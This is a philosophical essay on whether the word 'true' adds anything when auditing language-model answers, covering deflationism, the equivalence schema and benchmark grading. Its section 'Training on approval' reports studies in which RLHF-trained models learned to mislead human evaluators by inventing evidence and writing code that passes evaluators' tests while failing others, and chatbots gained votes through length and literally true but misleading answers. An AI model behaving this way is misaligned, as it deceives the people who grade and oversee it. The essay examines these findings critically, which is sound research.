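# Does the word "true" add anything when auditing an AI system's answers? The redundancy view of truth and its limits

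## The redundancy view of truth and what an audit of model answers involves

The redundancy view of truth is the view that "it is true that p" has the same content as "p", for any sentence p. On this view, someone who tells you it is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia has told you only that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Philosophers usually credit the view to Frank Ramsey, who set it out in 1927. It is a form of deflationism, the view that truth has no underlying nature and that the word "true" serves only an expressive purpose. Opponents of deflationism think truth does have an underlying nature, and most often take it to be a correspondence between a claim and the facts.

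The question of what "true" adds also comes up in auditing language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary prose. Suppose an auditor asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The auditor checks an atlas and writes in the file, "The model's answer is true." In one way, the auditor could obviously have written "Canberra is the capital of Australia" instead, because the same atlas settles both sentences and there is nothing further to check for truth. But someone who read only the auditor's note, without the model's answer, would learn nothing about Australia.

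### From the scent of violets to the colour of snow

In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), the German logician Gottlob Frege (1918) noted that putting "It is true that" in front of "I smell the scent of violets" seems to leave the content unchanged, so that calling the thought true adds nothing to it. Yet a few lines later he wrote that it is a great success when a researcher, after long hesitation and laborious inquiry, can finally say "What I conjectured is true". In that sentence, the word "true" does seem to add something.

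Frege held that a declarative sentence, by its form, already presents its content as true. The word "true" doesn't supply this assertive force or restore it where it is missing. An actor's assertion is only pretend, like stage thunder, even if the script includes the word "true". By the same reasoning, a model's answer makes the same claim with or without "It is true that" at the start. A 1906 fragment, translated in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, gives an arithmetic example in which "It is true that 2 is prime" adds nothing to "2 is prime".

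Sakuragi (2006), in *Frege's Redundancy Thesis*, argues that this does not make Frege a deflationist, because truth is indispensable to Frege's picture of judgement and assertion. Frege described judging as recognising that a thought is true, and logic as the science of the most general laws of truth, which suggests he did not think the concept was empty.

Ramsey had fewer reservations. In his half of Ramsey and Moore's symposium paper *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he set out to show that there is "no separate problem of truth but merely a linguistic muddle". He started with cases where the proposition, the thing a person believes or asserts, is "explicitly given". "It is true that Caesar was murdered" adds nothing to "Caesar was murdered", and "It is false that Caesar was murdered" means that he was not. People use the longer phrases for emphasis, for style, or to mark a statement's place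 in an argument. Ramsey thought the real difficulty was explaining what it is to judge or assert that Caesar was murdered. An auditor faces a version of this difficulty because grading an output requires knowing what it claims.

A. J. Ayer, who took up the view in the 1930s, put it more drastically. *Deflationism*, by Bar-On and Simmons, quotes him as saying that "to say that a proposition is true is just to assert it", and that to call it false is just to assert its contradictory. He held that the two words "connote nothing" and serve to mark assertion and denial. He concluded that it makes no sense to ask for an analysis of the concept of truth.

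The American philosopher W. V. Quine distrusted propositions and applied "true" to sentences instead. Putting quotation marks around "Snow is white" gives us a name for the sentence, and adding "is true" to that name gives us a statement about snow again. "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white", Quine wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) reproduces. He called the truth predicate, the expression "is true", a device of disquotation. Disquotation is the step from "the sentence 'snow is white' is true" to "snow is white", or back again.

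### The equivalence schema and its three strengths

All these authors lean on a single pattern, the equivalence schema:

'p' is true if and only if p.

Replacing the letter with a sentence gives an instance, such as "'Canberra is the capital of Australia' is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia". The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to imply all the instances of a schema of this kind. Another version, for propositions, starts "The proposition that p is true". Hardly anyone disputes the instances, and correspondence theorists accept them too. Deflationists go further and hold that the instances, taken together, are all there is to say about truth.

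Philosophers disagree about how strong the "if and only if" is in "'p' is true if and only if p". On the weakest reading, it means only that both sides are true or both are false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia if and only if 37 + 15 = 52" is true on this reading, although its two halves make different claims. On a stronger reading, necessary equivalence, the two sides must have the same truth value in every possible situation. "37 + 15 = 52" and "All triangles have three sides" meet this condition because neither could have been false, but they still differ in meaning. The redundancy view requires the strongest reading, on which the two sides have the same meaning.

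That reading faces an objection from a principle that, as Künne recounts, the nineteenth-century philosopher Bernard Bolzano added to the schema: if it is true that p, then it is true *because* p. This seems right. It is true that Canberra is the capital because Canberra is the capital, not the other way round. But if "it is true that p" and "p" express the same proposition, then that proposition explains itself, which nothing should be able to do. Künne examines whether this refutes Frege's claim that the two are identical. A defender of redundancy could answer that this "because" spells out what a phrase means rather than explaining a fact, as when we say that a man is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man. The answer has some force, but it needs an account of why "because" works differently in such cases. The weaker readings avoid the problem, and the weakest is enough for an auditor.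 If the two sides merely agree in truth value, then finding out that Canberra is the capital is enough to justify the grade "true".

### Four kinds of deflationism

Writers on truth have used the labels loosely, sometimes interchangeably, but four positions are worth keeping apart.

On the redundancy view, "true" adds no content to anything people say with it. Ramsey held this even for "He is always right", where ordinary English has no obvious way to do without a word like "true". He thought such sentences need the word only for grammatical reasons.

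Disquotationalism, the position of Quine and later of Hartry Field, treats "true" as a genuine predicate of sentences with a logical function. For example, a speaker who trusts Joe but missed his remark can say "What Joe said is true". Bar-On and Simmons spell out what the speaker conveys as an endless disjunction: Joe said "aardvarks amble" and aardvarks amble, or Joe said "bison bathe" and bison bathe, and so on through every sentence of Joe's language. Nobody could finish saying this disjunction, but the truth predicate lets the speaker express it in five words.

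Paul Horwich's minimalism applies "true" to propositions. Its axioms are all the instances of "The proposition that p is true if and only if p". Horwich regards these as basic, meaning that no deeper fact about truth explains them. He also takes them to be necessary, but does not treat their two sides as synonymous. Nobody can write the theory down in full, because it has infinitely many axioms and some of them concern propositions that no one can express. Horwich accepts this limitation. He rejects the alternative of a single formula that generalises over all the instances, because the special quantifier it needs is itself usually explained in terms of truth.

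According to the prosentential theory, which Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap put forward in 1975, "true" is not a predicate at all. If Mary remarks that Chicago is large and John replies "If that is true, it probably has a large airport", then "that is true" stands in for Mary's sentence as "she" might stand in for Mary. It takes all its content from the earlier sentence. But it is not quite redundant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth* points out that a speaker who repeats somebody's sentence instead of saying "That is true" commits "a kind of assertional plagiarism", because the repetition does not acknowledge the earlier speaker. Similarly, an auditor who just copied "Canberra is the capital of Australia" into the file would leave out that the model had given this answer. The theory's weakness is the awkward paraphrasing it requires. In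 its original form, it turns "It is true that humans are causing climate change" into "Humans are causing climate change. That is true", which states the same content twice. Robert Brandom's later version avoids most of this awkwardness, but it still has to explain why "is true" behaves so much like a predicate when people reason with it.

### No property, or a thin one

Deflationists also disagree about whether truth is a property. Quine and the prosententialists say it is not. This view is hard to defend, because "is true" looks grammatically like "is metal", and most people would agree that being metal is a property. Horwich and others therefore accept that truth is a property but deny that it has an underlying nature.

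The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the milder position with two true claims that have no shared explanation. Venezuela's political history explains why Caracas is the capital, and the physics of the solar system explains why the earth revolves around the sun. On this account, being true is more like being a game than being a mammal. Common descent explains why whales and mice are both mammals, but little unites chess and catch as games.

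Correspondence theorists think all truths have something in common. On their view, a claim is true if and only if it corresponds to some part of reality, and "true" describes this relation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes the whiteness of snow necessary but not sufficient for the truth of "snow is white", since the correspondence must also hold, whereas for a deflationist the whiteness of snow is enough. A correspondence theorist can fairly object that, given what the sentence means, the correspondence holds whenever snow is white. They mention the relation to explain *why* the equivalence schema holds, which deflationists decline to do. J. L. Austin defended a view of this sort in 1950. According to Kelly, Austin held that "is true" is not redundant because it can be analyzed as describing the use of a sentence to refer to a historical situation.

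Frege thought every such analysis went in a circle. If truth were agreement with reality, then to find out whether an idea was true, we would have to find out whether it was *true* that the idea agreed with reality, and the same question would arise again. Frege's own remark about the violets weakens this argument. If "it is true that the idea agrees with reality" has the same content as "the idea agrees with reality", then finding out whether the idea agrees with reality leaves no further question to answer. Ramsey's objection is simpler and avoids this problem. He argued that saying there exists a fact that Caesar was murdered is only a roundabout way of saying that Caesar was murdered, so the talk of facts analyses nothing.

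### Transparent and opaque ascriptions

The example of the stranger with the torn-out note illustrates the distinction between transparent and opaque ascriptions of truth, which matters more for auditing than the choice among the four positions. A transparent ascription states the claim it calls true, as in "It is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia." An opaque ascription does not, as in "The model's last answer is true." Frege's example about violets is transparent, and his example about the researcher's conjecture is opaque.

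Deleting "it is true that" from the transparent kind leaves a complete sentence, with the same content if the redundancy view is right. Deletion doesn't work on the opaque kind, because removing "is true" leaves only "the model's last answer", a noun phrase that asserts nothing.

Some opaque ascriptions are also blind, as when the speaker has no idea what Joe said, but others are not. The auditor who wrote "The model's answer is true" had the answer on the screen. The auditor could infer from the note that Canberra is the capital of Australia by adding a premise recorded in the file, that the model's answer was that Canberra is the capital. The reverse inference needs the same premise. Canberra would still have been the capital if the model had answered "Sydney", so the fact about Australia alone does not establish that the model got anything right.

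### The four steps of an audit

In outline, an audit of a model's answers has four steps. First, the auditor records the outputs word for word in a log. Second, someone works out what each output claims and states it in a form complete enough to check. This step is needed because a model asked for the capital of Australia may reply with the single word "Canberra" or include the answer in a paragraph about Parliament House. Third, a judge, who may be a person or another model, grades each claim. Finally, the auditor states a general finding about the log or the model.

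A log of four answers is enough to show how this goes:

| Entry | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra is the capital of Australia | True |
| 2 | 37 + 15 = 52 | True |
| 3 | The Danube flows into the Black Sea | True |
| 4 | The Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658 | False (the year was 1648) |

The judge needs an atlas to check the first and third entries, addition for the second, and a history book for the fourth. Each claim is written out at this step, so "true" occurs transparently: the judge could write "It is true that the Danube flows into the Black Sea", or drop the first four words. The general finding, "Three of the four answers are true", does not state any of the claims. The log is short enough that the auditor could write everything out instead: Canberra is the capital of Australia, 37 + 15 = 52, the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and the Peace of Westphalia was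 not concluded in 1658. Every item on that list is correct, but the list does not mention the model, so a reader could not tell that the model had got a date wrong.

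## Grading one answer: how the word "true" drops out

The judge graded the third answer in the log "True". Written out in full, the grade is the sentence "The model's answer that the Danube flows into the Black Sea is true". Getting rid of the word "true" takes two steps. The long subject of that sentence includes a report that the model gave this answer, so the first step is to turn the report into a clause of its own:

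The model answered that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and it is true that the Danube flows into the Black Sea.

The second clause is now a transparent ascription, so the auditor can delete "it is true that":

The model answered that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and the Danube flows into the Black Sea.

Wittgenstein did the same in his manuscripts of the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as equating "What he says is true" with "He says 'p', and p is the case".

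The word "true" is gone, but the report that the model gave the answer remains, and nothing in the redundancy view justifies dropping it. The auditor needs the log to check that the model gave the answer, and an atlas to check the answer itself.

The auditor has nothing to check beyond the answer and the facts about the river. Suppose the auditor proposes a separate test for truth after the judge consults the atlas. If the test always agrees with the facts about the river, it adds nothing. If it ever disagrees, the auditor will have to write something like "The Danube flows into the Black Sea, but it is not true that it does", which contradicts an instance of the equivalence schema that even correspondence theorists accept. It might be worth consulting a second atlas, since the first could be wrong, but that would only provide more evidence about the river.

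The fourth answer, which was wrong, works the same way. A sentence is false if and only if its negation holds, so "The model's answer that the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658 is false" becomes:

The model answered that the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658, and it was not concluded in 1658.

The correct year is not part of this, because the grade "false" only rules out 1658.

A grading scheme needs a third grade for refusals. If a model replies "I don't know", its answer is not true, but that doesn't make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a sentence neither true nor false leads to a contradiction, because the schemas for truth and falsity then yield both "not p" and "not not-p". A refusal avoids this contradiction because it contains no answer to put in place of "p".

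### Grading against a reference answer

Benchmarks of factual knowledge use a third grade for this reason. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a short reference answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it down to 1,000 questions and repaired many of the references. One question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and the reference answer is June 24, 1896. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the paper's tests, grades the answers. It receives the question, the reference (called the "gold target" in the instructions) and the answer, and must return "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

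An answer is correct if it contains the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. Spelling, grammar and word order do not matter. The instructions include worked examples for a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, with Malia and Sasha as the reference:

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| "sasha and malia obama" | Correct |
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I would have to double check | Correct |
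| "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" | Incorrect |
| "Malia." | Incorrect |
| One of them is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted |

The grade definitions do not use the word "true". The judge compares contents. The second answer in the table sounds unsure but still passes, because it commits to the right names. "Malia." fails and the fifth answer does not, although both give one correct name. This is probably because replying "Malia." to a question about the children's names implies that the list is complete.

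The judge never looks at the world, only at two pieces of text. To get from a match to a fact, the auditor needs another premise:

1. The model answered that p.
2. The reference answer has the same content as p.
3. Things are as the reference answer has them.
4. Therefore p.

Line 1 comes from the log and line 2 from the judge. Line 3 depends on whoever wrote the reference and on the sources they used. An answer that conflicts with the reference is graded "incorrect" by a similar argument, which uses the same third line and ends in "not p".

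A shorter version of these instructions was still in use in October 2026. *Cortex* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it "gives the same information as the gold target" and as incorrect if, among other things, it "adds a false claim". This rule is stricter than the one in SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues discuss the question of who governed Assam from February to May 1949. A model named the right man, Sri Prakasa, but added that he stayed in office until May 1950. Under their instructions, the judge ignores the addition unless it contradicts the reference. Under the rule in *Cortex*, the judge would also have to find out when he left office, which the reference does not show. The word "false" is useful in this rule because whoever wrote it could not know which claims an answer would add.

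### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose the answer key for the Westphalia question misprints the date as 1658. A judge who follows the instructions will grade the model's wrong answer "correct" and an answer of 1648 "incorrect". When somebody notices the misprint, the auditor will reverse both grades, even though neither the answers nor the date of the peace has changed. So the reference, like the atlas, is evidence for the correct answer, and matching it can't be what makes an answer correct.

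Haas and colleagues give figures that bear on how often this happens, though not a clean error rate. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they checked the remaining 1,218 questions against the original sources and against models with access to search. They threw out 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources supported more than one answer, then another 44 whose sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the reference. Together that is about 12% of the questions. They also corrected some references but don't say how many.

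The 12% includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong references, so it may overstate how many references were wrong. It probably also overstates the problem in the original SimpleQA. When Haas and colleagues chose which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got "wrong", and a faulty reference makes that result more likely. Still, an auditor who relies on a published answer key should expect some of the logged errors to be mistakes in the key. If the rate of such mistakes is known, the auditor can correct for it when counting grades.

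A grading prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) allows for correct answers that match none of the references. The judge first compares the answer with the references. If none of them matches, the judge considers whether the facts in a note compiled from Wikipedia make the answer correct anyway.

Some changes to a grading scheme change what counts as a pass rather than correct a mistake. Haas and colleagues gave many of the numerical references an acceptable range. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and a model answered that the exact number was 2,111,532. The original judge marked this incorrect, but the new judge, allowing roughly 5% either side, marked it correct. If the reference is right, then by the equivalence schema the model's claim is false, since the exact number was not 2,111,532.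 The new judge in effect graded a looser claim, that there were about 2.1 million visitors. That claim is sensible to grade, but the model claimed to give the exact number. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

"Incorrect" can be just as loose. Under the revised rules of *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of the benchmark, gibberish now counts as incorrect instead of not attempted. So does an answer that gives a name when the question asked for a date. But gibberish makes no claim, so it cannot be false, and the name might appear in a true sentence. A correct answer has to be true and also has to answer the question. For example, "37 + 15 = 52" is true, but it is not a correct answer to a question about the capital of Australia. Relevance also concerns the answer's content, so requiring it doesn't introduce truth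 as a further property.

### Fact, evidence and approval

The prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* has another interesting feature. After judging whether the answer is correct, the judge must give the probability "that a careful human fact-checker would judge the answer correct". That is a different matter, because careful fact-checkers sometimes make mistakes. At least three standards can go by the name "correct", and for the fourth answer in the log they come out as follows:

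| Standard | The answer passes if |
|---|---|
| Fact | the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658 |
| Evidence | the available evidence supports the claim that it was concluded in 1658 |
| Approval | the judge accepts the answer |

Eliminating the word "true", as at the start of this section, works only for the standard of fact. A judge whose only history book contains the misprint has good evidence for 1658 and will approve that answer, but the peace was concluded in 1648. A model that correctly guesses Mohammed Racim's birthday meets the standard of fact without any evidence. A judge in a hurry may approve an answer because it is well written, regardless of the facts or the evidence.

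Philosophers say that someone has warrant for a claim when they have good enough evidence to assert it, whether or not it is true. Crispin Wright argued in 1992 that deflationists cannot explain the difference between warrant and truth without giving up their view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument relies on negation.

A judge with no atlas and no knowledge of European rivers has no warrant for "The Danube flows into the Black Sea". That lack of warrant doesn't give the judge warrant for "The Danube does not flow into the Black Sea", because the judge has no evidence either way.

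If a claim is not true, its negation is true, whereas a claim and its negation may well both be unwarranted. Suppose that "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" is not true. By the equivalence schema, the Danube does not flow into the Black Sea. Applying the schema to the negated sentence then shows that "The Danube does not flow into the Black Sea" is true. Truth and warrant must therefore be different standards, and this argument uses only the schema, which deflationists accept. Wright concluded that "true" expresses its own norm for assertion, which is more than deflationists can allow for a word that is supposed to have no descriptive function.

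It is hard to dispute that a statement may be justified without being true. Wright includes this in his list of platitudes about truth (Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, 2022, *The Alethic Platitudes, Deflationism, and Adverbial Quantification*). The disagreement is mostly over whether the difference between justification and truth is a problem for deflationism.

Ian Rumfitt replied in 1995 that Wright had left denial out of the deflationist's resources. People deny claims as well as assert them, and they can have grounds for either. Rumfitt called grounds for denial an anti-warrant. A deflationist can then treat "is not true" as a device for rejecting a claim, which a speaker may use whenever they have an anti-warrant for it. The judge with no atlas has neither a warrant nor an anti-warrant, and so should write neither "true" nor "not true". On this account, the behaviour of "true" under negation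 doesn't reveal any norm beyond justified assertion and justified denial.

This seems right as a description of when a judge may write down a grade, because no judge can do better than follow the evidence. It fits less well with what happens when the misprint is discovered. The judge with the bad history book was fully justified in grading 1658 "true", but the auditor will say that the grade was wrong all along, not merely that the evidence has changed.

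Hartry Field and Paul Horwich took a different line, which copes better with this case. They agreed with Wright that there is a norm beyond warrant, but denied that it causes any trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who has good evidence that snow is green and asserts that it is. Something is still wrong with her assertion, because snow is not green. Stating what is wrong with it doesn't require the word "true". Likewise, the norm that the fourth answer in the log breaks is:

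If the model answers that the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658 when it was not, the answer is open to criticism.

This norm is about a peace treaty, and it goes beyond warrant because it applies however good the model's evidence was. According to Field and Horwich, we need "true" only to state the norm for all claims at once. Field added that people can want all their beliefs to be true in the disquotational sense, and can badger one another into wanting it. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge restate the general norm as "For all p, if p, then it is correct to believe that p", and they point out that deflationists still need to explain how "for all p" works. Grading one answer whose content is on the page doesn't require that explanation.

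Huw Price defended a position between Wright's and the deflationists'. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge (2023), in *Answering the conceptual challenge*, list him with Wright as a critic who appeals to the normative role of truth, but note that he does not believe in a substantive property of truth. Price held that speakers follow a norm of truth in addition to norms of sincerity and warrant, and that this norm makes disagreement matter. Suppose one auditor's book gives 1648, another's gives 1658, and both have good reason to trust their books. If warrant were the only standard, each could accept that the other had done nothing wrong and let the difference stand. In practice, each thinks the other is mistaken, and they look for a third book.

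Price's explanation of why people argue is plausible, and the equivalence schema alone doesn't provide one. The schema implies that the two auditors cannot both be right, but not that either of them cares. But for grading, Price's norm requires no more than Field's and Horwich's. Under Price's norm, an answer of 1658 is wrong if the peace was not concluded in 1658. The auditors would settle their dispute by finding out the date.

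### Training on approval

The gap between fact and approval matters in practice because developers train language models on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training would make the model more accurate if approval always matched fact.

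*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the prepared tests, 34 on average. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

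For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained the general one on public votes on chatbot answers, and the task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about such reading passages. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

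They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task. The readers had three minutes per output, while the programmers had ten and could run the code. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output, and the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. "Approval" here means that the evaluator was more than 50% confident that the output was correct.

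| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they cherry-picked or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

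These evaluators were trying to find out whether p, not rating style or friendliness, and they had money at stake. They used "correct" to mean factually correct, but their verdicts recorded their approval. The time limits surely made this worse, and small models from 2023 are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. But the experiment establishes that approval and factual correctness can diverge under ordinary training methods, without anyone intending it.

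More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI models each train a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Each trainer then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. Measured against a fixed reference model, the median gain in the visitors' ratings was 28 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% share of the votes. The median gain on benchmarks was 2% of the gap between the base model and the reference model, and scores on knowledge and coding benchmarks mostly fell slightly. Across the ten chatbots, gains in votes were unrelated to gains on benchmarks.

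One trainer concluded that answer length was "the only lever" on votes. Another chatbot, whose typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, gained 172 points with visitors and hardly anything on benchmarks. Huang and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of the votes, because the trainers also had extra time and computing power. Visitors were also choosing the better answer, which need not be the more accurate one. The benchmarks didn't measure only factual accuracy either. One chatbot's scores fell sharply, mainly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software could read.

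Grading by fact can miss misleading answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language in a test about shopping advice. One was paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. A judge who checks such statements one at a time will correctly grade each one "true". Whether an answer is misleading is therefore worth auditing separately from whether its claims are true.

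### Could approval be what truth is?

Some philosophers would resist the contrast between fact and approval. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose that truth for conversational language models is consensus, which people and models establish together through feedback. They note that a model trained only on text has no senses, so its only links to the world are its training data, human feedback and what users type, all of which people can alter at will. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to hold that they are. They conclude that correspondence to the world is the wrong standard for such a system. On their view, the correct outputs are the ones people endorse through feedback, and negative feedback works as a sanction, much as disapproval does among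 speakers.

The equivalence schema provides a way to test this. Suppose that the people giving feedback reward the model for saying that apples are rainbow-coloured. Then:

1. "Apples are rainbow-coloured" is true if and only if the feedback endorses it. (Consensus)
2. "Apples are rainbow-coloured" is true if and only if apples are rainbow-coloured. (Schema)
3. Therefore apples are rainbow-coloured if and only if the feedback endorses "Apples are rainbow-coloured".

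The third line is absurd, because nobody can change the colour of fruit by clicking a rating button. We must therefore reject either the schema or the consensus theory, and we have much better reason to keep the schema.

Wright's point about negation is a further problem for the consensus theory. If nobody has ever given feedback on whether the Danube flows into the Black Sea, the feedback endorses neither the claim nor its negation, so on the consensus theory neither is true. Applying the schema to both yields the contradiction that the Danube does not flow into the Black Sea and that it is not the case that it does not. A defender could say that truth depends on what people *would* endorse if someone asked them. That covers claims nobody has given feedback on, but it doesn't help with the apples, since people can be wrong about things they have been asked.

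Arai and Tsugawa's own account of the word "true" also counts against their position. They follow Robert Brandom in holding that to call a claim true is just to express commitment to it. An auditor who calls "Apples are rainbow-coloured" true is then committed to apples being rainbow-coloured, and no auditor who can look at an apple should accept that, whatever the feedback was. They also write that the truths a model learns from people "can be easily distorted by humans", but feedback can distort the truth only if there is a truth that the feedback did not create.

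The best defence of Arai and Tsugawa's claim is probably to stress the words "for language models". The claim is then about which outputs count as right moves in the practice that trains the model, not about apples. This describes what RLHF rewards quite accurately, but an auditor who wants to know whether to believe the model's answer is asking about apples. By the consensus standard, the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment became more correct during training, yet they still failed the tests.

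The right answers in the reading task also came from people, namely three to five readers with no time limit, so a consensus theorist could object that the experiment only compared a hasty consensus with a careful one. But the careful readers deserve more trust because they had time to read the passage. If consensus made an answer correct, it would not matter how the readers had reached it.

It is also unclear that the feedback amounts to a consensus. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often rate outputs without having a settled opinion. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Opinions vary more about harm than about factual questions about rivers, but a standard that depends this much on which raters are included is a weak basis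 for a theory of truth.

The content of a claim determines what the judge has to check. Some claims are about approval. "Most visitors preferred the longer answer" is true if and only if most visitors preferred the longer answer, so their votes settle the matter. Canberra's status as the capital also depends on human decisions, but those of Australia's lawmakers, not those of the people who rate chatbots.

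So when a judge can check a single answer, its correctness depends almost entirely on its content. The judge needs to know what the answer claims, whether that claim answers the question, and whether things are as claimed. The judge uses evidence to find this out, and only then decides whether to approve the answer. The hard decisions in the benchmarks were mostly about what an answer claims, such as whether "Malia." means that there is only one child, or whether an answer that gives an "exact number" of visitors claims to be right to the last digit. The equivalence schema doesn't help with these decisions, because the judge can't apply it until someone has decided what to put in place of "p".

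## From a string of words to a claim that can be checked

Suppose the log had a fifth entry, which read "It was founded there two years later." The equivalence schema applies to this sentence too, so "It was founded there two years later" is true if and only if it was founded there two years later. This doesn't help a judge who doesn't know what was founded, where, or two years after what, because disquotation connects a sentence to the world only for someone who already understands the sentence.

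### Sentences and propositions

In 1994 Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith turned this point into a dilemma for deflationists. The dilemma concerns what exactly the word "true" applies to in the schema, for example when the answer is "The Danube flows into the Black Sea".

One option is the sentence, meaning the string of English words. Whether the sentence is true depends on what its words mean as well as on the river, but the right-hand side of the schema mentions only the river. Suppose English speakers had always used "the Danube" as their name for the Rhine. The rivers would run where they do now, but the sentence would be false, because the Rhine flows into the North Sea.

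The other option is the proposition that the Danube flows into the Black Sea. A change in English can't make that proposition false. But the schema then looks trivial, because this proposition is by definition the one that is true if and only if the Danube flows into the Black Sea.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several deflationist replies. Deflationists can accept that their doctrine is trivial, since trivial doctrines are at least true. They can also blame the triviality on the concept of a proposition, and point out that this triviality leaves open whether truth has an underlying nature. Hartry Field still applies truth to sentences, but only to interpreted ones, which already have meanings. Once we hold the meaning of "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" fixed, it is much less obvious that its truth requires anything beyond the river flowing there.

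An auditor needs less than any of these replies offers, because the weakest reading of the schema is enough for grading, and the objection about sentences doesn't apply to it. The dilemma still shows that somebody has to work out what the words mean, whichever option we choose. A deflationist who applies "true" to propositions has to say which proposition a sentence expresses, and one who applies it to sentences has to say what interpreting them requires. Heck concludes in *Against Disquotation* that the disquotational theory is as much a view about content as about truth.

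Heck points out a strange consequence that Field accepts. If calling "Snow is white" true is just calling snow white, then the sentence would still have been true if it had meant that pigs fly, because snow would still have been white. Something similar can happen in an audit. Suppose a user tells a model to call Sydney "Canberra" for the rest of a conversation, and the model later writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia". An auditor who only removes the quotation marks will grade this true, but in that conversation the sentence meant that Sydney was the capital. The auditor has to translate the sentence before grading it, even though it is in English.

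### Answers in a language the auditor cannot read

Field thinks "true", in its purely disquotational sense, applies only to sentences the speaker understands. His reason is that calling a sentence true has the same cognitive content for the speaker as the sentence itself (given that the sentence exists). Someone who doesn't understand "La nieve es blanca" therefore doesn't understand "'La nieve es blanca' is true" either.

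For other sentences, Field has an extended sense of "true". A foreign sentence is true in this sense if a sentence that the speaker understands translates it and is true in the pure sense. Suppose a model answers "A Duna a Fekete-tengerbe ömlik" and the auditor reads no Hungarian. The grade then depends on three premises:

1. The model answered "A Duna a Fekete-tengerbe ömlik".
2. "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" is a good translation of that answer.
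3. The Danube flows into the Black Sea.

The auditor gets the system's words from the log, their meaning from a translator and the geographical facts from an atlas. If the translator had mistaken the Danube for the Rhine, the auditor would have marked a true answer false and could not have found the mistake by checking an atlas.

Field, following Quine, argues that we can judge whether a translation is "good" by practical standards, without assuming that the two sentences share a meaning or content. Several translations may then be equally acceptable, which is tolerable as long as they all get the same grade. If they don't, the auditor has to report which translation the grade was for.

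A harder case is a sentence that can't be translated into one the auditor understands. Heck gives an example from set theory, "If there are measurable cardinals, then there are sets that are not constructible". An auditor who knows no set theory has no sentence of their own that matches it. On Field's account, this auditor can copy "true" from an expert's report but can't understand what they have written. That seems too strong. It is fair to say that the auditor doesn't know what they have certified, but they do know that the grade commits them to the sentence's claim and that they must withdraw the grade if the expert finds a counterexample.

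Translation alone isn't enough for understanding either. With a Hungarian–Finnish dictionary and some grammar, an auditor who reads neither language could turn the answer into Finnish and still not know which river to look up. Heck illustrates the difference with a table that lists athletes' nicknames beside their ordinary names. One reader might learn from it only that "Big Papi" and "David Ortiz" name the same person, while a reader who already knows who David Ortiz is can learn whom "Big Papi" refers to. A judge needs this second kind of information about an answer.

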